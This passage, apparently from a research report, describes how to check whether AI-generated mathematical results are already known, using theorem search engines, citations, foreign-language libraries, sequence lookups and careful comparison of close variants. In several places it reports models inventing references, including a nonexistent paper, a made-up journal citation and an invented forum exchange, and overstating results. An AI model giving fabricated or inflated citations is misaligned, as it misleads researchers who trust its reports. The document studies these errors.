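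For two distances, the construction uses all d(d + 1)/2 lists of d + 1 digits in which two digits are 1 and the rest are 0. These lists are points in a d-dimensional slice of (d + 1)-dimensional space. Any two of them have either one 1 in the same position or none, so only two distances occur. The upper bound on the number of points is (d + 1)(d + 2)/2, and both counts are close to d²/2 when d is large. The same argument for n − 1 distances shows that the number of points needed, divided by dⁿ⁻¹, approaches 1/(n − 1)!, which is the limit Erdős had asked about. A search that finds a related theorem can therefore help a model re-derive a known result without leading it to a source that states that result.

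Erdős Problem 707 asks, roughly, whether every finite Sidon set is part of a perfect difference set. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference between two elements occurs twice. A perfect difference set is a set of remainders on division by some number, whose differences include every nonzero remainder exactly once. According to Feng and colleagues, a 2025 paper on the problem explains that an offhand example published by Marshall Hall in 1947 already disproves this. Hall published the example decades before Erdős asked the question, so he had no reason to present it as an answer. AI played no part in finding the disproof.

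The answer to Problem 397 had appeared in a contest, the 2012 Chinese selection test. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways for products of central binomial coefficients (the middle numbers in the even rows of Pascal's triangle) to be equal when no coefficient appears more than once. In December 2025, Aletheia found a simple construction showing that there are infinitely many, before GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found the same one. Contest problems usually circulate as exercises on forums and in training booklets, and neither TheoremSearch nor Matlas lists either kind of source.

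A good result can also go unnoticed even when its author understands exactly what they have proved. The Gaussian correlation inequality concerns random points that cluster around a centre in a bell curve. For any two convex shapes symmetric about that centre, it says that the chance of a point landing in both is at least the product of the chances of it landing in each. Mathematicians had tried to prove the general version for about forty years before Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, succeeded in 2014. He posted his proof on arXiv and published it in the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*, which few specialists read. Most experts ignored it until Rafał Latała and Dariusz Matlak wrote an exposition at the end of 2015.

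Royen had typed his proof in Microsoft Word. TheoremSearch gets almost everything in its index from arXiv, but all three of its parsing methods need a LaTeX file. They could not extract a theorem from a paper posted there as a PDF made in Word, so the index could miss that paper even if it was in English and free to read.

### Theorems in other languages

A search may miss a foreign-language source because the index does not include it or because the index fails to match it with a query in English.

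The first problem comes largely from how Matlas selects its sources. All five publishers on its textbook list are in Western Europe or the United States, which excludes textbooks published only by Russian, Chinese or Japanese publishers. The congress-citation requirement has a similar effect on journals. A prominent German or French journal can qualify, but a regional journal published in the local language will rarely collect 50 citations from congress speakers.

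The second problem depends on how the engine represents a theorem. Alexander and colleagues had a language model write a short English description of each statement, and they embedded that description instead of the original formula. Theorems from a French paper also get English descriptions, so most of the language difference disappears before anyone searches. Descriptions for 9.2 million theorems cost about $4,000, so the cost of translation is hardly an obstacle for a text that an index builder already has.

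Ju and colleagues' system expands each statement with the definitions it depends on and embeds the result. They describe no translation step, so an English query would have to match a German theorem directly. Multilingual embedding models are meant to place a sentence close to its translation, but part of an embedding can reflect the language. Even if this moved German theorems only slightly further from an English query, a few dozen loosely related theorems in an index of millions of English statements might rank above the right German one and push it out of the first 20 results.

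The size of this effect in mathematics remains unclear. Ju and colleagues report no retrieval scores for Matlas in any language. Alexander and colleagues used 111 queries covering theorems in 65 papers, mainly in algebraic geometry and analysis, but give no separate scores by language. Their testers already knew the papers' authors and their work well, so the test can't show how well the engine finds theorems by forgotten authors.

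Alexander and colleagues do cite one case in the other direction. One of the old results that AI tools had "solved" again was a theorem on approximation by algebraic numbers. It appeared in a 1961 paper by Eduard Wirsing with a German title, though the paper's age may have mattered as much as its language.

### Sources that models found and experts had missed

Language models are better at this kind of search than the cases so far suggest. They made several of the best literature finds on the Erdős problems, one of which involved a paper in German.

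The searches started with Problem 339 on the Erdős Problems site, which is about additive bases. A set of whole numbers is an additive basis of order r if every large enough integer is the sum of at most r of its elements, with repeats allowed. The squares, for example, are a basis of order 4. Erdős and Graham asked whether the sums of exactly r different elements must make up a positive share of all integers. Their question appeared in a 100-page paper full of other problems, so anyone following the citations would have to work out which of roughly 700 later works deal with it. Visitors to the site had already discussed the problem. GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's page.

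Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke then had GPT-5 look for solutions to every problem listed as open, as they describe in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. For each problem, they gave GPT-5 the page and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress and to ignore the "open" label. GPT-5 also filtered its own responses. The search found published solutions to ten problems, including 339, and noteworthy partial results on ten more. In a deleted post, Kevin Weil mistakenly presented the ten solutions as discoveries, calling the problems "previously unsolved", though finding them was impressive as a literature search.

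Problem 1043 is the most striking example. Take a polynomial with leading coefficient 1, and consider the region of complex numbers where its absolute value is at most 1. Must this region cast a shadow of length 2 or less in some direction? Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961, in a side comment between two theorems. He noted that a star-shaped figure from his 1959 paper leads to a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction. The 1959 paper contains most of the argument and is in German. The review of the 1961 paper in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database, doesn't mention the comment, and many readers had missed it. GPT-5 found it, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

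A theorem index would not have helped much here, because the answer has no theorem number. GPT-5 could find it only by reading the text around the theorems. For Problem 515, it also found a 256-page survey that, on page 27, connects the problem with a 1984 paper. A model that reads whole papers can therefore find material that a list of extracted statements leaves out, as long as it has access to the papers.

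Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress. They don't report how many published solutions it missed, but later discoveries give a rough upper limit.

Within about three months, people and other models had traced answers to at least seven more problems (281, 333, 397, 591, 659, 705 and 992) to earlier sources. The October finds include problem numbers as high as 1079, so these seven were very probably on the site when GPT-5 searched. If so, GPT-5 found ten of at least seventeen answers, a recall of at most 59%. Counting only the four that Feng and colleagues classify as explicitly solved in the literature (333, 591, 705 and 992) raises the maximum to ten of fourteen, or 71%. The real figures could be much lower, since nobody knows how many answers remain undiscovered in the literature.

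Aletheia's record is similar. Feng and colleagues at first reported eight problems whose answers turned out to be in the literature already. Aletheia found the sources for five, and people found the other three. It did well with Problem 705, whose answer is in a 1999 doctoral thesis by Paul O'Donnell and two articles in *Geombinatorics*, a small specialist journal. For Problem 1105, it correctly identified an unpublished paper but invented a journal reference for it.

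Models therefore do better than the twelve-work test alone suggests, although Erdős's name often helps them find a source. The 1984 paper that settles Problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question, but GPT-5 still found it. The source for Problem 1089 doesn't mention the question either, and people rather than Aletheia found the published answer.

### Searching beyond the index

A novelty check can find some of these missed results by searching sources that theorem indexes leave out. Most of these sources are free, and a model with web access can do much of the routine work.

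A search for an old result can start with a survey or recent paper that restates it, because these use current terminology and their reference lists lead back to sources that no index contains. For example, one user of TheoremSearch needed a structure theorem for a type of Lie algebra (an algebraic system used to study symmetry). A book attributed the theorem to a 1967 work by George Seligman, but the user skimmed its hundred or so pages several times without finding the proof. TheoremSearch's first result was the statement the user needed, in a 2009 paper.

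A search can also follow citations forward. If the candidate statement grew out of a question in a known paper, a later work citing that paper may contain the answer. Problem 339 shows why people rarely finish this search and why a model can. The model should get the full text of each paper and instructions to check remarks, examples, footnotes and exercises. Otherwise it will overlook the kind of passage that answered Problems 707, 1043 and 1089.

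zbMATH Open has reviews and summaries of papers going back to 1868, including those from the German yearbook that covered mathematics until the Second World War. A review can show what a paper proves even when the paper is not online or is behind a paywall. But reviews can omit important details, as the MathSciNet review of Pommerenke's paper did when it left out the one relevant sentence. Finding nothing in the reviews is therefore weaker evidence that a result is new than finding nothing in the papers themselves.

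National digital libraries fill other gaps. Numdam offers free access to French journals and seminar notes, and Math-Net.Ru does the same for much of the Russian literature. It helps to search these libraries in the language of the source. Translating a search term literally may not be enough, because the other language often has its own standard mathematical term. The algebraic term "field", for example, is "Körper" in German and "corps" in French, both of which literally mean "body". Spellings of names also vary. Chebyshev appears as "Tschebyscheff" in older German papers and "Tchebychev" in French ones, so a search for a single spelling will miss some papers. A model can quickly list these variants and translate a promising page well enough for someone to decide whether to read further.

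A wrong reference may still be worth following up, because it can point to the right part of the literature. In his chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Timothy Gowers describes asking GPT-5 Pro for the source of a step in a proof. It first gave him a paper that did not exist, by a real author who had worked on closely related topics. When he complained, it named a highly relevant paper that seemed to contain exactly the result he needed, but it got the authors wrong. Somebody still has to open the source before counting it as prior work.

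Some sources can be found only by asking people. Tenenbaum knew of Rogers' theorem when five experts in the same field did not. Feng and colleagues once believed that nine of Aletheia's autonomous solutions were new. The number fell as they searched the literature, and fell again after they circulated the solutions privately among outside experts. Specialists have little time, so it makes sense to ask them last and to send a single precise statement with a list of the sources already searched. The best person to ask may not work on the problem. For Problem 1089, it would have been someone who studies sets of points with few distances, a subject with its own literature and its own name for the quantity Erdős had asked about.

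## Searching for a known result in other words or at another level of generality

A search can miss a theorem in its index because the theorem's author used terms the searcher didn't think of. A disguised restatement is a known result expressed in other terminology, with another field's objects, or at another level of generality.

### Seven ways to disguise a theorem

In 1935 Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved a theorem about sequences of numbers. Its best-known form is that any sequence of n² + 1 distinct numbers contains a monotone subsequence of n + 1 terms. A subsequence is what remains after you delete some of the terms, and it is monotone if it only increases or only decreases. With n = 2, any sequence of five distinct numbers contains a monotone subsequence of three. In 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, for example, the terms 1, 2, 4 increase.

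| Change | The theorem after the change | Connection with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed terms | Every permutation of length n² + 1 contains the pattern 12…(n + 1) or its reverse. | Only the order of the numbers matters, so they may as well be 1, 2, 3 and so on. |
| Another field's objects | Take n² + 1 points in the plane, no two on the same horizontal or vertical line. Some n + 1 of them lie on a path that always climbs, or always descends, from left to right. | Plot each term's value against its position in the sequence. |
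| Complement | From any n² + 1 distinct numbers in a row, you can delete n² − n and leave the rest in increasing or decreasing order. | This leaves n + 1 numbers. |
| Contrapositive | If a sequence of distinct numbers has no monotone subsequence with more than n terms, it has at most n² terms. | "If A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A". |
| Changed parameters | Every sequence of N distinct numbers has a monotone subsequence of at least √N terms. | Set N = n² + 1. A whole number of at least √N must then be at least n + 1. |
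| Special case | Any 17 different numbers in a row include five that increase or five that decrease. | Set n = 4. |
| Broader theorem | Every sequence of mn + 1 distinct numbers contains an increasing subsequence of m + 1 terms or a decreasing one of n + 1. | Set m = n. |

According to Art of Problem Solving's *Erdős–Szekeres Theorem*, the mn + 1 version is the full result and the n² + 1 version is the most common in competitions. Sometimes the literature contains a broad theorem only as separate cases in different papers. Suppose one paper had proved the mn + 1 version for m ≤ n and another for m > n. Together they would cover every case, but a judge that compared the candidate statement with one paper at a time would find each one narrower and might conclude that the broad theorem was new.

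Some fields also have a duality, a rule that turns one true statement into another by swapping two kinds of object. In the projective plane, where parallel lines meet at infinity, swapping "point" and "line" turns "any two points lie on exactly one line" into "any two lines meet in exactly one point". A candidate can therefore be the dual of a published theorem, even if nobody has written out the dual before.

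A word search finds texts that share words with the query. Someone who searches for "monotone subsequence" won't find the permutation version or the one about points, and a search for "n² + 1" misses the versions with 17, √N and mn + 1. The contrapositive keeps most of the original words, so a search that accepts partial matches could find it, but a search for the exact phrase "contains a monotone subsequence" would not.

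Searching for a formula can also miss a known result, because authors choose their own notation. Erdős asked for the maximum total side length of n non-overlapping squares inside a unit square. Singh (2026), in *On a square packing conjecture of Erdős*, calls this maximum f(n), while *Tiling a unit square with 8 squares* (2011) calls it ψ₁(n). Erdős's conjecture is written f(k² + 1) = k in the first paper and ψ₁(k² + 1) = k in the second, so a search for either formula misses the other paper.

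Embedding search works better for synonyms, since it should place "monotone" close to "increasing or decreasing". It is likely to work less well when the connection takes a calculation. Nothing in the wording of the special case indicates that 17 is 4² + 1, and the search may place the version about deleting terms among results on sorting.

### Rewriting theorems before anyone searches

When they build their indexes, TheoremSearch and Matlas both remove some of the differences in wording and notation that hide a known result. TheoremSearch does this with short English descriptions, which Alexander and colleagues call slogans. They told the language model DeepSeek V3 to write slogans that state the main result without symbols, proof details or references to the rest of the paper. A slogan for the Erdős–Szekeres theorem might read "every sequence of distinct numbers contains a monotone subsequence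 at least as long as the square root of its length". Slogans omit arbitrary letters such as f and ψ₁, and they resemble mathematicians' search queries. They can also omit a hypothesis or a constant, so the judge still needs the original statement.

Each slogan's embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. Comparing a query with 9.2 million such lists in full would be slow, so TheoremSearch first reduces every number to a single bit and looks for slogans whose bits mostly match the query's. For a request of 20 results, it collects 240 candidates this way and then ranks them using the full lists. The whole search takes about three seconds. A theorem that isn't among the candidates can't appear in the results, even if the full comparison would have ranked it highly.

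Very short queries work badly because the model is suited to text as long as a slogan. Alexander and colleagues found that typing the query twice, as in "Landau equation Landau equation", gives much better results, and the website now does this automatically.

Matlas fills in definitions instead. Suppose a paper calls a sequence "n-tame" if it has no monotone subsequence with more than n terms, and later proves that every n-tame sequence has at most n² terms. Someone who doesn't know the word "tame" couldn't find that theorem. Ju and colleagues use a language model to record which earlier statements each statement depends on. They then sort the paper's statements into layers, starting with those that depend on nothing earlier, and fill in the definitions one layer at a time. The system therefore processes the definition before the theorem, and can rewrite the theorem as "every sequence with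 no monotone subsequence of more than n terms has at most n² terms".

This removes names that one author invented, but a theorem about permutation patterns will still be stated in terms of permutation patterns. An error in an early definition can also spread to every later statement that uses that definition.

### What the 111 queries measured

TheoremSearch and Matlas both use the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so testing them on the same theorems would give a fair idea of which kind of rewriting helps more. Without scores for Matlas, the evidence here comes from TheoremSearch's test.

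| System | Right theorem ranked first | Right theorem in the first 20 (Hit@20) |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch | 17.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.1% | 27.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 11.7% | 19.8% |

On 111 queries, the Hit@20 scores correspond to 50, 30 and 22 theorems. TheoremSearch's advantage over Gemini comes entirely from theorems ranked further down the list, which matters for a novelty check because the judge reads all 20 results. With so few queries, the margin of error on the 45.0% is about nine percentage points.

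The scoring was harder on the chatbots. Alexander and colleagues counted a miss if a chatbot found the right theorem but gave the wrong theorem number. That is reasonable for someone who needs a citation, but the answer could still have been useful in a novelty check. The chatbots also tended to list several theorems from one paper in a row. Gemini's answers covered an average of 11 different papers per query, compared with 17 for TheoremSearch.

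Embedding slogans instead of raw LaTeX raised Hit@20 from 9.0% to 25.2% when Alexander and colleagues used a small embedding model, Gemma 0.3B. They report this comparison only for the small model, so the gain may differ for the larger one. Hit@20 also depended on which model wrote the slogans. On a collection of 7,356 statements in algebraic geometry, it was 73.7% with slogans by DeepSeek and 84.2% with slogans by Claude Opus 4.5. These scores are higher than 45.0% partly because a small collection contains fewer similar theorems that could rank above the right one.

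The test is weak evidence of how often search finds disguised restatements. The mathematicians wrote their queries from memory, without looking at the slogans, so they couldn't copy the wording. But people who remember a theorem usually remember its vocabulary and level of generality too, whereas a program that reaches the same theorem by another route may state it in another field's terms. Alexander and colleagues also used their test data to choose the embedding model and the prompts, which tends to inflate the final score. For well-disguised results, the true success rate is probably below 45%.

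### Erdős Problem 1026

In 1973 Erdős asked another question about monotone subsequences, which Michael Steele later quoted in a review: given distinct numbers x₁, …, xₙ, determine the largest sum of a monotone subsequence. Under the literal reading, the answer depends on the numbers, and a computer can find it quickly. Under the more interesting reading, the numbers are positive and add up to 1, and the problem is to find the largest c(n) such that some monotone subsequence is guaranteed to have sum at least c(n).

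The question became Problem 1026 on the Erdős Problems website. People later traced the answer, at least when n is a perfect square, to a corollary in *1-color-avoiding paths, special tournaments, and incidence geometry* by Tidor, Wang and Yang (2016).

A tournament is a set of points with an arrow between every two of them. In the kind needed here, the points stand in a row and every arrow runs from left to right. A sequence becomes such a tournament when each term is a point, and the arrow between two terms is red if the later one is larger and blue if it is smaller. The terms along a path of red arrows then form an increasing subsequence, and those along a path of blue arrows form a decreasing one.

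Tidor and colleagues give every point two weights, a red weight rᵢ and a blue weight bᵢ. Let R be the largest total red weight along any red path, and B the largest total blue weight along any blue path. They prove that

**B × R ≥ b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + bₙrₙ**

If every weight is 1, this is the Erdős–Szekeres theorem again, because B and R are then the lengths of the longest decreasing and increasing subsequences, and their product is at least n. For Erdős's question, set both weights of each point to xᵢ. Now B and R are sums of monotone subsequences, so neither can exceed the largest such sum, S. It follows that

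**S² ≥ x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²**

For the sequence 2, 1, 4, 3, the largest increasing sum is 2 + 4 = 6 and the largest decreasing sum is 4 + 3 = 7. Their product is 42, which is more than 30, the sum of the squares of the terms. S is 7, which is more than √30 ≈ 5.5.

The corollary ends with the sum of squares, so bounding c(n) takes one more step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if n numbers add up to 1, their squares add up to at least 1/n. Hence S is at least 1/√n, and so is c(n).

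When n = k², no larger sum is guaranteed. We can arrange k² almost equal numbers so that no monotone subsequence has more than k terms, as in the order 2, 1, 4, 3 for k = 2. Each number is about 1/k², so the largest monotone sum is about 1/k. For other values of n, the bound can be too low. Any two numbers form a monotone sequence, so c(2) = 1, whereas 1/√2 is about 0.71.

The corollary appears under the heading "Application to a problem of Erdős", but the paper's title and abstract are mainly about coloured paths and points in space. The abstract mentions monotone subsequences only to say that the paper's main question generalizes the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. The corollary begins "In the above situation" and relies on the problem stated just before it for the condition that the subsequence is monotone. TheoremSearch indexes corollaries but not problems, so a slogan written from the corollary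 alone would describe an inequality between a maximum and a sum of squares. Matlas fills in dependencies, which could restore the missing condition, but it takes its papers from journals, not arXiv.

Specialists knew the paper. *Color-avoiding directed paths in tournaments* (2025), for example, cites it. Someone who followed citations of Steele's review, or asked a person working on tournaments, would have had a good chance of finding it.

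The problem also has a geometric form. Each term xᵢ corresponds to a square with side xᵢ. The square's right edge has a horizontal coordinate equal to the largest sum of an increasing subsequence ending at xᵢ, and its top edge has a height equal to the largest sum of a decreasing subsequence ending there. If the later of two terms is larger, it can extend every increasing subsequence that ends at the earlier one, so its square lies entirely to the right of the earlier term's square. If the later term is smaller, its square lies entirely above. The squares therefore never overlap, and they all fit inside a square of side S.

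Comparing areas gives the sum-of-squares inequality, and comparing side lengths gives a second bound. The sides add up to 1, and n squares packed into a square of side S have a total side length of at most f(n) × S, where f(n) is the maximum in Erdős's packing question. So c(n) is at least 1/f(n). If Erdős was right that f(5) = 2, then c(5) is at least 0.5, which improves on the 0.447 from Cauchy–Schwarz. A paper that proves an upper bound on f(n) could therefore contain part of the answer to Problem 1026 without mentioning subsequences.

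### The eigenvector-eigenvalue identity

The same theorem can also appear in many forms that are hard to recognize. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. In 2019 three physicists and Terence Tao published a formula that gives the size of each entry of an eigenvector from eigenvalues alone, for Hermitian matrices, which include all symmetric matrices of real numbers. They soon learned that the formula was already known, and traced its history in a survey, *Eigenvectors from eigenvalues* (Denton, Parke and colleagues, 2019).

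Let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of the matrix. Delete row j and column j, and let μ₁, …, μₙ₋₁ be the eigenvalues of what remains. If vᵢⱼ is entry j of the eigenvector of length 1 for λᵢ, then

**|vᵢⱼ|² × (product of λᵢ − λₖ over all k ≠ i) = product of λᵢ − μₖ over all k**

Denton and colleagues give the example of the matrix with rows (1, 1, −1), (1, 3, 1) and (−1, 1, 3), which has eigenvalues 0, 3 and 4. Deleting the first row and column leaves the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which has eigenvalues 2 and 4. For the eigenvalue 0, the square of the eigenvector's first entry is therefore (0 − 2)(0 − 4) / ((0 − 3)(0 − 4)) = 8/12 = 2/3. This matches the eigenvector itself, (2, −1, 1)/√6, whose first entry squared is 4/6.

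The survey lists more than two dozen earlier works that contain some form of this identity, and about half a dozen independent discoveries. Their fields include numerical computing, random matrices, chemical graph theory and neutrino physics.

Carl Jacobi had essentially the same formula in 1834. He wrote it for quadratic forms, which are sums of terms such as x² and xy. He used cofactors (signed determinants of the matrix with a row and a column deleted) where the modern version uses eigenvalues of the smaller matrix. Georgi Šilov's 1969 textbook states it for a quadratic form restricted to a hyperplane. A section of Christopher Paige's 1971 thesis called "A Useful Theorem on Cofactors" covers only tridiagonal matrices, whose nonzero entries all lie on or right next to the main diagonal.

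In 1934 Karl Löwner published a formula for how a quadratic form's eigenvalues change when you add the square of a linear expression. The identity is a limiting case of this formula, though the two look like different theorems. If you add a larger and larger number to one diagonal entry of a matrix, one eigenvalue grows without limit and the others approach the eigenvalues of the matrix with that row and column deleted.

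Robert Thompson's 1966 version is more general than the 2019 one. If an eigenvalue is repeated, both sides of the 2019 formula are zero and it gives no information, while Thompson's is still informative. But he presented it as a step towards a series of inequalities, so a description of his paper's main results could easily leave it out.

Most of these authors didn't know about each other. Denton and colleagues graphed who cited whom and found the graph only weakly connected, with many early works missing from later chains of citations. Following references from one version would therefore have missed many of the others. They also say the changing notation made the identity hard to find with ordinary search engines. The references came together only after readers of a popular science article about the 2019 rediscovery wrote in to say where they had seen the identity.

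The identity also follows quickly from Cramer's rule, a standard textbook result, so a specialist could call it known without finding an earlier statement of it. A search can therefore look for both earlier versions of the formula and familiar theorems that yield it in a few lines.

### Rewriting the query

A searcher can also try several disguises on purpose. The simplest way is to have a language model restate the candidate in the terms of each field where it might occur, and then search for every version. For Problem 1026, the queries could include:

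- the largest sum of a monotone subsequence of positive numbers
- a weighted version of the Erdős–Szekeres theorem
- maximum-weight increasing subsequences, as computer scientists call them
- the heaviest single-coloured path in a tournament with two colours
- the total side length of squares packed into a square.

The first three need only synonyms and general knowledge. The last two depend on translations that someone has to discover first, so a model is more likely to suggest them if they are already standard. A graph theorist's version of the eigenvector identity is fairly easy to produce. A graph can be stored as a matrix with a row and a column for each vertex, and deleting a row and its matching column removes a vertex. The query would be about the eigenvalues of a graph with one vertex removed.

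Every rewording needs a check, because a model that drops the word "positive" or "distinct" will search for a different theorem. More queries also mean more chances of a false match. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one comparison in 1,000, and that its mistakes are independent. It will make at least one false match about 2% of the time with 20 results, and about 11% of the time with 120 results from six queries. The extra queries are still worthwhile if someone reads the matches before discarding a candidate.

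### Searching for generalizations and for pieces

A checker can start a search for a more general theorem by replacing the candidate's specific numbers with formulas (such as 17 and 5 with n² + 1 and n + 1), removing one hypothesis at a time, or replacing a particular kind of object with the family it belongs to. Some of the resulting statements will be false, but this does no harm if they are used only as search queries.

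These rules lead to some generalizations but not others. In Problem 1026, dropping the requirement that the numbers add up to 1 is a natural step. The theorem of Tidor and colleagues gives every term two unrelated weights, which is a much less obvious step.

Breaking the candidate result into pieces can help, because a search for the full statement alone depends on someone having written down that exact statement. One user of TheoremSearch wanted a reference for the fact that a smooth variety (roughly, a smooth shape defined by polynomial equations) over a certain kind of number system always has a point with coordinates in that system. The user saw that this would follow from a stronger theorem and a small lemma, and searched for the lemma. The first result was a generalization of the lemma in the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry.

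The opposite approach is to search for special cases. If the candidate holds for all m and n, searching for m = n or for small values may turn up a paper that deals with one case and cites work on others. Together, these cases may cover the whole candidate.

### Looking up a theorem by its numbers

Some theorems can be found by searching for data instead of words. In *Fingerprint Databases for Theorems* (2013), Sara Billey and Bridget Tenner proposed indexing results by "fingerprints", small pieces of data that don't depend on the author's language or notation. Their main example was the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where you can enter the first few terms of a sequence and see where it has appeared before.

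Suppose a program proposes a formula for the number of ways to order 1, 2, …, n without an increasing subsequence of three terms. For n = 1 and n = 2, every ordering qualifies, so the counts are 1 and 2. For n = 3, only the ordering 1, 2, 3 fails, which leaves 5 of the 6. Counting by computer gives 14 for n = 4 and 42 for n = 5.

Looking up 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 leads to the Catalan numbers, which also count the ways to arrange n pairs of brackets correctly and the ways to cut a polygon with n + 2 sides into triangles. The nth Catalan number is (2n choose n)/(n + 1), which gives 70/5 = 14 for n = 4. The lookup would have been the same if the program had described its orderings as permutation patterns or as points in the plane.

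The fifth term matters here. The sequence (3ⁿ⁻¹ + 1)/2 also begins 1, 2, 5, 14, but its next term is 41.

Even 20 terms can be too few to identify a sequence. Erdős Problem 321 asks how many of the numbers from 1 to n you can choose so that no two different groups of them have reciprocals with the same sum. You can choose all of them up to n = 5, but at n = 6 you have to leave one out because 1/2 = 1/3 + 1/6, so the sequence begins 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5. According to its entry in the OEIS, it first differs from another sequence, A384927, at the 21st term. The contributor who computed the first terms had stopped at 20, so anyone who looked up only those terms would have found that they all matched the wrong sequence.

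A sequence lookup can also miss a known result if a change of parameters has shifted or rescaled the sequence. The Mian–Chowla sequence starts with 1, and each new term is the smallest larger number that keeps all sums of two terms different. It begins 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21. The OEIS also has separate entries for the same sequence with 1 subtracted from every term (0, 1, 3, 7, 12, 20) and for the sequence doubled and then reduced by 1 (1, 3, 7, 15, 25, 41). These entries link to each other, but the OEIS doesn't list every sequence in all its forms. A careful lookup should also include the sequence without its first term, shifted by 1, and divided by any common factor.

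Pages on the Erdős Problems website have a field for related sequences in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The page for Bloom's *Erdős Problem #14*, for example, lists A143824. A match in the OEIS can therefore lead searchers to a problem they would not have recognised from its wording.

This method works best for counting problems and for questions about the largest or smallest possible object of each size. It requires a theorem to produce numbers that anyone studying it would compute in the same form. The theorem that every continuous function on a closed interval is bounded produces no such numbers, and neither does an inequality that holds for some unspecified constant. For Problem 1026, the values of c(n) at the perfect squares are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which are too common to identify the result. The eigenvector-eigenvalue identity gives no obvious numbers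 to search for either, because it holds for every Hermitian matrix and two people testing it would probably choose different matrices.

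## Comparing a new statement with the textbook theorem it resembles

A search wide enough to find a known theorem stated in different terms also returns theorems that only resemble the candidate. If the judge accepts one of them as the same result, the check makes a false match. Statements close to a famous theorem are probably most at risk, because the theorem has many published variants and appears often in language models' training data.

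### Small changes that make a different theorem

Changing a few words can turn a true theorem into a false statement. The first row below reorders the quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every" and "there is".

| Change | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | For every whole number, there is a larger prime. | There is a prime larger than every whole number. |
| Hypothesis | Every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, is bounded. | Every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints excluded, is bounded. (1/x is a counterexample.) |
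| Constant | Four colours are enough for any flat map. | Three colours are enough for any flat map. |

The statements in each row share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings should be close. This helps a search, because a close variant may contain the candidate, but it is a problem when a program treats closeness as proof that two theorems are the same.

AViD mostly avoids this by using similarity only as a first filter. It passes a search result to the judge if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is at least 0.40, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. A near copy of a textbook theorem should score well above 0.40, so the judge has to detect the changed word.

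AViD's search of Mathlib has no such filter. The search engine returns no similarity scores, so AViD takes the first result with a complete proof as a match. It found a match for all 18 textbook statements that reached this stage, but Porto points out that it could have reported "no match" only if the engine had returned nothing. AViD could therefore match a new theorem to whatever in Mathlib was nearest.

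A model judge may also fill in the famous theorem's hypotheses from memory and then conclude that the two statements agree, because it has seen the famous version many times and the candidate perhaps never. This error is hard to catch, but similar ones appear in proofs that models write. In the Banach space project, Acuaviva and Acuaviva found that the model's proofs for four of the five main problems were essentially correct, but that in a few places it misattributed a theorem or cited a result imprecisely. An author can correct a loose citation without changing the proof, but the whole verdict of a novelty check depends on citing the known result accurately.

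A model may also cite a theorem that doesn't exist, just as GPT-5 invented a forum exchange to defend its answer to the clique question. Or it may cite a real theorem but overstate what it covers, as Aletheia did for Problem 1040. The second error is harder to spot because the paper is real and on the right subject.

### Four theorems about separated vectors

The toroidal Elton–Odell theorem, which Acuaviva and Acuaviva published in July 2026, differs from three older results by only a few words. All four concern how far apart infinitely many unit vectors (vectors of length 1) can be in an infinite-dimensional space. The distance between two vectors x and y is the length of x − y.

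Two of the results use a different distance, called toroidal distance, which can be used when the vectors can be multiplied by complex numbers. The toroidal distance between x and y is the smallest distance between x and θy over all complex numbers θ of absolute value 1. For example, the vectors x and −x are at distance 2, but their toroidal distance is 0 because multiplying by θ = −1 turns one into the other.

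| Result | What some infinite sequence of unit vectors satisfies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kottman's theorem | Every distance is greater than 1. | Classical |
| Elton–Odell theorem | For some ε > 0, every distance is at least 1 + ε. | Classical |
| Strict toroidal version | Every toroidal distance is greater than 1. | Known before 2026 |
| Uniform toroidal version | For some ε > 0, every toroidal distance is at least 1 + ε. | Open until 2026 |

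The first two hold in every infinite-dimensional normed space (one with a notion of length), and the last two hold in every complex one.

The two statements differ only in the word "toroidal" and the phrase "for some ε > 0". In the strict version, each pair of vectors has its own margin above 1, and the margins may shrink towards zero along the sequence. The uniform version reverses the order of the quantifiers and requires one margin that works for all pairs.

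The toroidal distance is never larger than the ordinary one, so in complex spaces the uniform toroidal version implies the other three. For a novelty check the opposite direction matters, and there the obvious arguments fail. To see why, take infinite lists of complex numbers that tend to zero, and let the length of a list be its largest absolute value. This space, called c₀, contains all of the following sequences:

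| First three vectors | Distance from the mth vector to an earlier one | Toroidal distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, …), (−1/2, 1, 0, …), (−1/2, −1/2, 1, 0, …) | 3/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, …), (−1/2, 1, 0, …), (−1/3, −1/3, 1, 0, …) | 1 + 1/m | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0, …), (1/2, 1/2, 1, −1, 0, …), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, −1, 0, …) | 1 + 1/m | √(1 + 1/m²) |
| (1, −1, 0, …), (1, 1, −1, 0, …), (1, 1, 1, −1, 0, …) | 2 | √2 |

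The first row has the separation that Elton and Odell guarantee, but not toroidal separation. Subtracting its second vector from its first gives (3/2, −1, 0, …), which has length 3/2. With θ = −1 you add them, and (1/2, 1, 0, …) has length 1. The second row satisfies only Kottman's condition. The third satisfies the strict toroidal condition but not the uniform one, since √(1 + 1/m²) gets as close to 1 as you like. The fourth, which comes from Acuaviva and Acuaviva's proof, satisfies all four conditions.

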